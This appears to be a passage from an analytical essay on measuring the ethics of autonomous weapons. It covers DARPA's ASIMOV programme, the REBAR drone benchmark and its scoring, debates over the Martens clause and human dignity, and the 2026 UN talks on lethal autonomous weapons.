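REBAR almost certainly came out of ASIMOV, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. ASIMOV does not build weapons or write their software. DARPA wanted a scale for autonomy modelled on the technology readiness level, a scale from the 1970s for rating how mature a technology is. It chose lethal weapons as the test case because they set the highest standard for any ethical benchmark.

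By "military operational values", DARPA means the qualities, principles and standards that people regard as important and that shape how soldiers act during operations. This definition covers what soldiers value, whether or not they are right to value it or anyone else does. In its call, DARPA narrows the definition by tying the benchmark to military doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement and any other ethical standards a researcher can list.

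DARPA also calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. *Meaningful Human Command* describes this intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end, which lets subordinates act without waiting for further orders. A drone that has lost its radio link would need something similar. But a drone that faithfully follows that intent behaves only as well as the commander wants it to, so much of the ethical restraint has to come from the legal limits.

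When DARPA (2024) announced seven ASIMOV contracts that December, it described the goal more broadly, as testing whether weapons can follow "human ethical norms". Kitware (2024), one of the seven contractors, described it as measuring alignment with US military operational values. A weapon could meet Kitware's version of the goal without meeting DARPA's, since many people reject some of the American military's values. DARPA set up a group to bring in views from outside the military, but its role is only advisory. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

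ASIMOV's status in late 2026 is unclear. DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional, so if the programme began when DARPA announced the contracts and ran for both phases, it would end in December 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page still describes the work in the present tense and mentions neither a second phase nor a cancellation. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, a summary of the agency's budget request for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, lists ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems among the planned work. This is weak evidence that the programme continued, because a budget request does not show what DARPA spent.

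The evidence that ASIMOV paid for REBAR is much stronger. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge DARPA funding in *REBAR* without naming the programme. But Arslan Basharat, the paper's last author, is the lead investigator on Kitware's $3.9 million ASIMOV contract. Four of the partners Kitware named in 2024 also appear on the paper: the University of Pennsylvania, Duality, Charles River Analytics and David Barnes LLC. The paper also uses the readiness levels and the five principles that DARPA's call specified.

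### Five principles for an organisation

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended the principles in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted them the next year.

- *Responsible.* People use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing and using the AI.
- *Equitable.* The organisation takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable.* The relevant staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its methods, data and design.
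- *Reliable.* The AI has well-defined uses, and the organisation tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses.
- *Governable.* The AI does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

None of the five principles mentions civilians, and most describe people's duties rather than machines' behaviour. A simulated flight cannot show whether a developer tried to reduce bias or kept records that an auditor could follow. Diller and colleagues also concede that simulation cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works, although deactivation is a large part of what "governable" means. A benchmark that scores a drone's behaviour can therefore cover only part of the principles.

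Several American allies have adopted similar lists. *Meaningful Human Command* names Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and notes that the definitions vary. Acceptance among friendly governments falls well short of universal acceptance. The Pentagon can also change its own standard, and its newer policy of "any lawful use" refers only to legality.

### From a principle to something measurable

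Diller and colleagues turn the principles into measurements by breaking them down in stages. The five principles divide into 43 key attributes, such as object detection. These divide into 121 "values, actions and behaviors", such as detecting the objects that matter to the task. The lowest level consists of 135 observables, which a computer can read from the record of a simulated flight, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. One observable can count towards several principles.

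To set up a test, a user describes a mission and a scene in ordinary English. A language model converts the description into a specification for a simulator, and other software produces thousands of variations that differ in conditions such as weather, GPS signal quality or the number of bystanders. The drone's software then flies the mission in a photorealistic simulation.

Testers can also replace the drone's vision with perfect information about the scene. If the drone still does the wrong thing, the fault lies in its reasoning. This improves on Arkin's simulations, which assumed correct identification throughout and so could not separate errors in vision from errors in reasoning.

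Other teams would break the principles down differently. The technology chief of CoVar, another contractor, said in a Duality press release that the company was defining "a new mathematics of ethics", which represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts (Military Embedded Systems, 2025). The meaning of a principle can also change in the process. DARPA's call gives the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system as an example of "reliable", whereas REBAR places it under "governable". Whoever breaks the principles down therefore has some freedom to decide what the Pentagon's words require.

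### How the scoring works

Each observable in a simulated run has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the scene and not on the drone. The drone either passes or fails. To pass the vehicle detection test, for example, it must detect the vehicle in at least half the camera frames in which the vehicle is visible. A pass earns a score equal to the test's difficulty, adjusted by up to four points for doing better or worse than the threshold, and a failure earns no score.

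At each higher level, the score is the *lowest* score among the tests the drone passed. Diller and colleagues also report a "confidence" figure, which in their worked example is the share of tests passed rather than a measure of statistical certainty. The example follows one key attribute through two runs, with three tests of difficulty 30, 80 and 50.

| | Test at 30 | Test at 80 | Test at 50 | Score | Confidence |
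|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone failed the easiest test in the second run, but its score rose from 30 to 50 because that test no longer counted towards the minimum. A drone that passed every test in both runs would have finished with a score of 30 and 100% confidence, while one that failed the easiest test both times would have finished with a score of 50 and 67% confidence. An official who compared drones by score alone would therefore buy the one that failed the test both times.

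Diller and colleagues intend the two numbers to be read together. The fall in confidence shows that the drone failed a test, but not which one. If the easy test was to avoid marking a target beside a school and the hard one was to spot a radar vehicle in fog, failing either would reduce confidence by the same amount. The problem is worse at the level of principles, because each principle draws on many tests. If one principle rested on 50 observables and a drone passed all of them except the one about civilians, its confidence would be 98%.

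Compliance with the laws of war is not averaged in this way, so a pilot who bombs a hospital cannot offset the crime with 49 lawful strikes. In Arkin's governor, a single prohibition was enough to stop an attack. REBAR's scores are safer to use at the lower levels, where individual failures are still visible, and Diller and colleagues report their own results at those levels.

### The drone trial

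They tested the benchmark on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, whose job was to search an area for military equipment such as a mobile radar and report its location. They generated 215 configurations by varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were present and how close they were. These configurations produced 12 levels of ethical difficulty.

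The drone was good at detecting objects and telling civilians from enemy personnel, and it usually completed its mission. But even in scenes with a low difficulty rating, its confidence was low on one attribute, holding back from marking a target when bystanders were near. Diller and colleagues conclude that this drone should not be deployed in areas likely to have civilian bystanders.

This is the most useful result in the paper. Measuring only overall mission success would have hidden the failure. Better cameras would not have fixed it, because the drone already recognized civilians well but did not change its behavior when they were near its target. A commander can act on this finding, for instance by using the drone only at sea or over empty desert.

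It is less clear how well the trial tested the benchmark itself. The drone's designers call its algorithm simple and list three conditions for engaging a target: a sufficiently certain detection, sightings from several angles and a consistent label across camera frames. None of these concerns bystanders, so a programmer could have predicted the failure by reading the rules. The trial also covered only one drone, so it cannot show whether REBAR would rank a careful drone above a careless one. Diller and colleagues plan to test more drones.

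In another simulation, the team changed only the targets' priority ranking, and the drone chose a different route. This is relevant to DARPA's interest in the commander's intent because an observer can trace how an order becomes an action. The simulation does not test whether the drone would question a bad order.

### What counts as ethical difficulty

REBAR's scores depend on the difficulty assigned to each scene. The only difficulty table that Diller and colleagues work through, for the task of detecting vehicles, lists four factors: hours until noon, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. These affect how hard a scene is to see, but not how hard it is to judge. A clear view at noon of a bomb-maker walking into a crowded school would rate as easy, while an empty field seen from high up on a rainy, foggy evening would rate as hard.

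This table covers only one observable, and the trial also varied the number and closeness of civilians. But DARPA wanted to find out how weapons reason about difficult attacks, rather than how well they detect objects. In its call, it suggested harder cases that the published trial did not include, involving perfidy, in which fighters pretend to be civilians or to surrender in order to attack, and changes to the rules of engagement during a mission.

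Diller and colleagues set a scene's difficulty at the lowest of its factors' ratings, so that a drone that succeeds is certified only for the easiest condition it faced. In their example, a scene with light rain (20) and somewhat thicker fog (30) has a difficulty of 20. By the same rule, a flight at noon through the heaviest rain and fog in the table would have a difficulty of just 10, because noon, the easiest time of day, is rated 10.

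This caution makes sense when a drone succeeds, but it can mislead when one fails. A "low difficulty" scene has at least one easy factor but may be hard in every other way, so the finding that the drone neglected bystanders even in easy scenes is weaker than it sounds. The advice to keep the drone away from civilians does not depend on that finding, since a drone that fails in hard scenes should not be near civilians either.

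Users can also edit the difficulty tables. This is practical, because fog matters more to a camera than to a radar, and the applicable laws may differ between missions. But two armies could then test the same drone and report different scores, or a manufacturer could raise a score by rating light rain as a severe challenge. DARPA hoped ASIMOV would give testers a common language. Scores can do that only if everyone who reports one also publishes the table they used.

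A benchmark could meet DARPA's targets even if it defined difficulty poorly. By the end of the programme, a benchmark had to cover 95% of the situations it was meant for and give the right level 95% of the time. DARPA's example of the second target measures consistency. If 30 of 50 nearly identical scenes get the same score, the result is 60%. A benchmark that consistently counted bad weather as moral difficulty would do very well on this measure. The advisory group judges whether the tests capture anything ethical, and DARPA set no numerical target for the group.

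Drinkall sensibly argues that military benchmarks in general are necessary before armies deploy AI but cannot settle what is lawful, who is responsible or what human dignity requires.

### Weights from information theory

REBAR's worked example gives every observable equal weight in the confidence figure. This is a value judgement, because an attribute that the designers split into ten observables counts ten times as much as one they left whole. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes calculating the weights from data instead. The paper is probably part of ASIMOV too. The Pentagon partly funded it, and ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* reports that a team including the three researchers' department at the University of New South Wales holds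 an ASIMOV contract.

Their reason is that a computer can simulate far more battles than a commander could review. People would choose the ethical measures, software would weight them, and people would then pick from a short list of plans. Measures that vary more would get more weight, because a measure that hardly changes is little help in making a choice. Akay and colleagues apply this to deaths, saying that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario.

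Akay and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data about an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. Force protection, meaning the protection of friendly troops, is more prominent in Scenario 1, while Scenario 2 is more ethically complex. Force protection averages 15 in Scenario 1 and 8 in Scenario 2, and proportionality averages 4 in Scenario 1 and 10 in Scenario 2. Each scenario's total is the sum of its averages multiplied by their weights, and a higher total favours using the weapon in that scenario. Scenario 2 has the higher total whenever proportionality has a weight above about 0.54. They calculate the weights in three ways.

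| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Total, Scenario 1 | Total, Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variation | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The entropy method calculates the share of an attribute's variance that falls in each scenario. For force protection the shares are 0.74 and 0.26, and for proportionality they are 0.2 and 0.8. It then calculates the entropy of the shares, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is highest when they are equal, and gives more weight to the attribute with more entropy. Akay and colleagues write that an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar in every scenario, but their formula gives it more weight. Using one minus the entropy, measured in bits, would match their stated aim. It would give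 proportionality a weight of 0.62 and rank Scenario 2 first.

The method that uses an expert's forecast has a different flaw. It gives proportionality a weight of 0.93 because the simulation differed from what the expert expected, not because the expert thought proportionality was important. If the expert had predicted proportionality's shares exactly, its weight would have been zero. When there are only two attributes, the third method gives them equal weights whatever the data.

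Better formulas could fix these faults, but the method would still rest on the value judgement that a consideration matters to the extent that it varies between plans. This is reasonable for choosing among acceptable plans, but it fails when no plan is acceptable. Suppose every plan for destroying one lorry would kill about 50 civilians, and the plans differ only in the risk to friendly troops. The deaths would count for little, and the software would recommend the plan that was safest for the troops, even though every plan would violate the principle of proportionality.

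Akay and colleagues acknowledge that these weights differ from human judgements of importance. They assume that a decision-maker has already approved the measures and set their scales to reflect how much each one matters, so the moral choice is made earlier. The selection of scenarios affects the weights too, because adding a few with low casualties would change how much casualties vary. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method to calculate its own weights in the field before deciding whether to fire. The people who picked the formula and the scenarios would then have decided how much civilian deaths count, perhaps without realising it.

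## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon wrote the principles behind REBAR for its own forces, while governments at the United Nations are trying to agree on rules for all armies. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the treaty's 128 parties agreed to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons but could not agree on whether it should be binding.

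The campaign for a binding treaty relies partly on the public conscience, a source of norms that Arkin's governor and REBAR both leave out.

### The Martens clause

The laws of war have referred to public conscience since 1899, in a sentence known as the Martens clause. Friedrich Martens, a Russian lawyer and diplomat, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference to end a dispute over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Belgium and other small states wanted the law to treat such people as lawful fighters, and the great powers did not. Martens's wording let both sides sign without settling the question.

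Governments have since put versions of the clause in many treaties, including the CCW. It also appears in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Under the clause, in cases that no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The experts provisionally agreed on these words, but lawyers have never agreed on their legal force.

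Britain gave the clause a narrow reading in 1995, when the International Court of Justice was considering whether nuclear weapons are lawful. Britain accepted that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty bans it. But it argued that the clause does not make any weapon unlawful by itself, so anyone who thinks a weapon is unlawful has to point to another rule that prohibits it. Russia went further and told the court that the clause no longer applied, because states had completed the code of law it was meant to stand in for.

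Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took the broadest view of the Martens Clause in his dissent, where he argued that humanity and public conscience could have legal force even without a treaty rule. If he was right, a weapon that people found abhorrent could be illegal before any government agreed to ban it. The majority of the court praised the clause as an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology, yet it did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Conscience alone is therefore unlikely to settle the case against a drone.

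The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese proposed a middle position in *The Martens Clause* (2000). Customary law normally requires that states behave in a certain way and believe the law obliges them to. Cassese suggested that where humanity or conscience is at stake, a strong and widespread belief could make up for limited practice. Earlier that year, a Yugoslav war crimes tribunal with Cassese as presiding judge had used the clause this way to support a ban on reprisals against civilians, although many states had not observed such a ban. This reading would help opponents of autonomous weapons more than the British one, since few armies have a long practice of using or renouncing them. It would still require most states to believe that the law forbids these weapons, and most of the states now calling for a new treaty do not claim that.

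The clause covers only cases that treaties leave open, so whether it applies to autonomous weapons is also disputed. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that existing treaties already govern the use of every weapon, which leaves the clause with little effect. Human Rights Watch replied in *Heed the Call* (2018) that no treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. Both are right about the treaties, but they disagree about how specific a rule must be to "cover" a case, which the clause does not define.

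But a government can use the clause without accepting the broad reading. Even if public conscience cannot make a weapon illegal, it can be a reason for governments to ban it. The countries that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 mentioned public conscience in the preambles of both treaties.

### The argument from dignity

Opponents of autonomous weapons need to explain what makes these weapons contrary to humanity or conscience. One answer is that they would kill unlawfully, but the law already forbids that. Another is that killing by machine violates human dignity, the worth every person has and others must respect even in war.

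Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that force legitimate in each particular case. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that autonomous weapons might be inherently wrong even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, held in a 2018 report on ethics that it matters how a person dies, including how the decision to kill was made.

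1. Every person has dignity, and an enemy soldier does not lose it by being a lawful target.
2. To respect a person's dignity while killing them, whoever decides on the killing must recognise them as a human being, understand what their death would mean, and judge that there is sufficient reason for it.
3. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, a description of what it should attack. It does not understand what a human being is or what a death means.
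4. The people who sent the weapon judged only that someone matching the profile might die. They did not consider the particular person it kills.
5. So nobody made the necessary judgement about that person, and the killing violated their dignity.

If the dignity argument is sound, better sensors would not resolve the problem, because a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still wrong the soldiers it killed. The argument applies only to weapons that attack people, since a gun that shoots down missiles does not violate anyone's dignity. This fits the position of the ICRC, which wants to ban every autonomous weapon aimed at people but allow some aimed at objects.

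The second step is the easiest to doubt. Soldiers often kill in panic or hatred without thinking about what the death means, and an infantryman who fires at a muzzle flash may never picture the person behind it. Either these killings violate dignity too, or the step sets too strict a requirement. Asaro and Heyns can answer that a soldier is able to recognise the enemy's humanity and may hold fire because of it. Heyns gave this point particular weight, since a person facing a machine has no hope of appealing to an attacker's humanity. Losing that hope matters to a wounded man crawling towards a ditch, but it makes little difference to someone shot by a sniper from a kilometre away, who never has a chance to appeal to anyone.

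### Mines and missiles

A more damaging objection is that many ordinary weapons also kill without anyone recognising the victim's humanity. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. A cruise missile flies to a set of coordinates, and the officer who launched it may not know who or how many people are there. If killing without recognition violates dignity, much of modern warfare has done so for more than a century, and autonomous weapons deserve no special ban.

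The best reply distinguishes missiles from mines. Neither can recognise the people it hits, but a person chooses the missile's target. An officer has judged that a particular building is worth attacking at a particular time, and that the people inside might die. An autonomous weapon keeps choosing targets after the last human decision, so there may be no human judgement about the people it finds.

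Mines also continue to select targets in this sense, and opponents of autonomous weapons generally accept the comparison. Article 36 (2024), a British disarmament group, notes that mines fit the definition of an autonomous weapon that governments were discussing at the time. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is almost identical to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. More than 160 states joined that treaty, so the comparison may strengthen the case for a ban.

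But the mine treaty supports the dignity argument less than it seems to. Governments banned mines mainly because they maimed farmers and children for decades after a war had ended, which a drone with an hour of battery life would not do. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have also withdrawn from the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that their objection to mines depended on how much they needed them.

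The reply about missiles also depends on how an army uses the autonomous weapon. If a commander sees a platoon in a wood and sends a drone to attack any soldier there within the next ten minutes, the commander has judged that these people may be killed, almost as an artillery officer would. If the same commander sends the drone to patrol a province for a month, the people it kills may not have been in the army when the drone took off. As the area and time increase, the judgement is less about the people killed, and there is no clear point at which the weapon stops being like a missile and becomes like a mine. The dignity argument therefore gives a strong reason to limit how far and how long a weapon may search for people, and a weaker one to ban every weapon that finds them by itself.

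### How anyone could know the public conscience

The clause includes no method for finding out what the public conscience demands. Campaigners have pointed to statements by religious leaders, scientists and Nobel laureates, but these reflect the views of only a few people. Governments represent more people but also have military interests. Opinion polls are the most direct evidence, and several have covered autonomous weapons.

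The political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned one of the first surveys on autonomous weapons, a 2013 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans. In it, 55% opposed using the weapons in war, 26% were in favour and the rest were unsure. The polling company Ipsos later told respondents that the weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones, and asked how they felt about their use in war. In 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries were opposed and 22% were in favour. Two years later, across 28 countries, 61% were opposed and 21% were in favour. When Ipsos asked the opponents why, 66% agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% agreed that they would be unaccountable.

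Opposition extended to countries that had the technology. In the later poll it was 55% in the United States and 58% in Russia, whose governments have since done the most to block a treaty. It reached 76% in Sweden, but in India more people supported the weapons than opposed them. Ipsos surveyed between 500 and 1,000 people in each country online, so in poorer countries its respondents were more urban and better educated than the population. The sample also left out many countries with recent wars on their soil. The polls are good evidence that most people in a few dozen countries dislike the idea of autonomous weapons. They cannot establish universal acceptance of that view, and even without the sampling problems they could not do so with a fifth of respondents in favour of the weapons.

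Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, objected that such polls ask about the weapons without giving any context. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he ran two experiments on Americans, giving randomly chosen groups different information before asking their opinion. In one, respondents who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more supportive of the United States doing the same. In the other, support for using the weapons rose sharply when they would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, so it is a weak basis for calling the weapons illegal under the Martens clause.

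Horowitz is right that a single poll percentage is not the public's settled judgement, but a moral conviction can be real even if it bends under pressure. Many of the troops in the army survey that Arkin used would have allowed torture to save a comrade, yet nobody concludes from this that the ban on torture is doubtful. The information in Horowitz's experiments also appealed mainly to American interests in keeping up with rivals and protecting soldiers. The clause protects everyone in a war, including enemy soldiers and foreign civilians, and the people whose side gains from a weapon are not the best judges of whether it is humane. A fairer experiment would also give respondents the reasons against the weapons, and would survey people who might be attacked with them.

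Later experiments come closer to testing the moral objection. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka gave a large sample of Americans different information about how often the weapons made mistakes. Attitudes depended significantly on whether respondents thought the machine more error-prone than a weapon under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. This is in tension with the Ipsos finding about a moral line. Perhaps many people who choose that answer from a list are really worried about malfunctions, in which case their objection would fade as the machines improved.

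The wording of a poll question can affect the answers as much as the information given before it. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports this figure and similar results for France and Germany. In the later Ipsos poll, only 56% of the British had opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. Opinion may have hardened since, but the simpler explanation is that a person can want to control a weapon without wanting to ban it. Even people who want an army to have such weapons would probably like some rules for them.

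A poll also measures first reactions, while "conscience" suggests a considered judgement. An assembly of ordinary people from many countries, who heard both sides and had time to argue, would be better evidence of that judgement. Until someone holds one, the polls support only the conclusion that most people start out uneasy about machines that choose whom to kill, and that many would accept them for a good enough reason.

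### Prohibited weapons and regulated weapons

Diplomats have been drafting a text in response to this unease since 2024. Its first article defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the kind of target beforehand. Otherwise, the definition could exclude every autonomous weapon, because a person always describes to the weapon what it should attack.

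The draft has two tiers. It prohibits some weapons and uses, and allows states to have the rest on certain conditions. As of December 2025, the prohibitions covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that no one could use in compliance with the laws of war. They also covered any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and any attack on civilians.

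These prohibitions add little, because armies are already forbidden to use indiscriminate weapons or to attack civilians with any weapon. Human Rights Watch makes this criticism in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) and asks for two further bans, on systems that target people and systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It bases the first ban partly on dignity and partly on the risk that algorithms will be biased in whom they attack.

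The July 2026 draft was weaker than earlier versions because it no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked governments to restore the restriction in a precise form. It would limit the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its normal route, perhaps minutes before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also proposed the ban on weapons that target people.

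The table applies the July draft, with and without these two additions, to some hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | July 2026 draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles | Allowed under human control | Allowed under human control |
| Drone that searches a marked area for tanks | Allowed under human control | Allowed under human control |
| Drone that attacks buses carrying troops | Allowed if its use can comply with the laws of war | Ruled out |
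| Drone that searches for enemy soldiers | Allowed if its use can comply with the laws of war | Ruled out |
| Weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The practical disagreement is in the third and fourth rows. The ICRC relies more on a prediction than on dignity to defend its position there. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because soldiers may be wounded, sick or trying to surrender. It adds that police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them. These are strong reasons, even for someone who rejects the dignity argument. But the prediction could turn out wrong. If a drone could one day recognise surrender more reliably than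 a frightened conscript does, the risk of unlawful killing would no longer justify a complete ban, and the ICRC would have to rely on its other reasons.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for what people should keep when weapons become autonomous. Broadly, it means that a person must understand, direct and answer for each use of force, but governments have never agreed on its exact content. In its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows for cases where the appropriate level is low. The draft combines the two in the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch does not mind which phrase governments use as long as the treaty spells out what the phrase requires.

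The December 2025 text spells it out through a list of measures that states "should" ensure:

- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations".
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a person's involvement, even by learning during the mission.
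- People can switch the weapon off in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a set perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The ban on learning a new mission in the field addresses much of Matthias's worry about machines that rewrite their own rules. The limits on area and time address the difference between the drone over the wood and the drone over the province. But none of the measures requires a person to approve each target. A commander who allows ten attacks on vehicles within five square kilometres during one hour meets the second measure without knowing which vehicles the weapon will hit.

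Whether this is *meaningful* control depends on what the control is for. In the draft, human judgement and control are needed so that the weapon's use complies with international law. Looser control would therefore be enough if it kept attacks lawful. On the dignity argument, a person's judgement about the victim is part of what makes the killing permissible, so nothing can replace it. Asaro's duty to judge each case would forbid the ten attacks unless someone looked at each target first. The word "dignity" does not appear in the December text, which comes closest to the idea in a brief reference to ethical considerations.

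Campaigners also want control for the sake of accountability. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty, holds that people can be meaningfully accountable only for weapons under meaningful human control. Sparrow raised the same problem about the responsibility gap. The draft takes the simpler position that responsibility always stays with states and individuals because nobody can transfer it to a machine. This is sensible as a statement of law, but it does not make it fair to blame someone who could not have foreseen what the weapon did.

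Where human control appears in the draft also became a legal question. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, reports that the chair of the expert group moved it from the part that restates existing law to the part with rules specific to autonomous weapons. This suggests that human control is a new requirement, so a government that believes existing law is enough has a reason to resist the move, even if its own officers already keep the weapons under close control.

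### The Review Conference of November 2026

According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair presented it to the CCW's parties as the conclusion of three years' work. Magnus Løvold, a writer who supports a treaty, calls the final version heavily watered down. The parties had to decide whether to turn the report into a treaty at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November.

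Most governments seemed to want an instrument on autonomous weapons. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The two counts are compatible because the resolution asked for "an instrument", which could be voluntary and is therefore easier to support than a binding one.

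Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol, the legal news service Jurist reports. In October they had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

This support was not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On the opening day Russia used this power to hold up the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that any rules have to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

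*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave ground during the final night. They started with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. They then retreated to an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", which governments would presume to be a protocol, and later dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold clearly takes sides, but his account of the outcome agrees with Jurist's.

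As a result, the expert group has a mandate to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and that decision will also require consensus.

Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, and his country's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, according to a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss government noted that the consensus rule had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots thought the outcome was the lowest common denominator.

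The Swiss have a point about the mandate. Since September the experts have been allowed to write the instrument itself, rather than only formulate its "elements". But the ICRC has the stronger argument on the most important question, whether the rules would bind anyone. The conference was supposed to decide that and left it open. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003, and the two states most opposed to this one can still veto it.

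Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW with governments willing to sign, which is how the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs came about. Such a treaty could come sooner and contain real prohibitions, since nobody would need to weaken it to get Russia's agreement. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and they are among the countries whose autonomous weapons matter most. It might still influence them by making the weapons disreputable, or by discouraging companies and allies from helping to build them.

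### Disagreement about values and disagreement about law

The great powers and the majority at the conference share the same values on several points. The experts formulated the draft's provisional text by consensus. Under that text, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, no one may aim such weapons at civilians, and people remain responsible for them. Russia and the United States take part in that consensus, and neither defended a right to use indiscriminate machines.

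Much of the open dispute is about whether existing law is enough. According to a Reuters report from March 2026 carried by ThePrint, Russia and the United States oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing laws sufficient, while others want new rules to close gaps in accountability. Two governments with the same moral beliefs about killing civilians can still disagree on this. One may think the term "excessive" harm is clear enough for a commander with a drone to apply, while the other thinks the law needs to limit where and for how long a weapon can operate. Evidence also matters, since it would be hard to call the law adequate if armies using autonomous weapons regularly killed civilians and no court could hold anyone liable.

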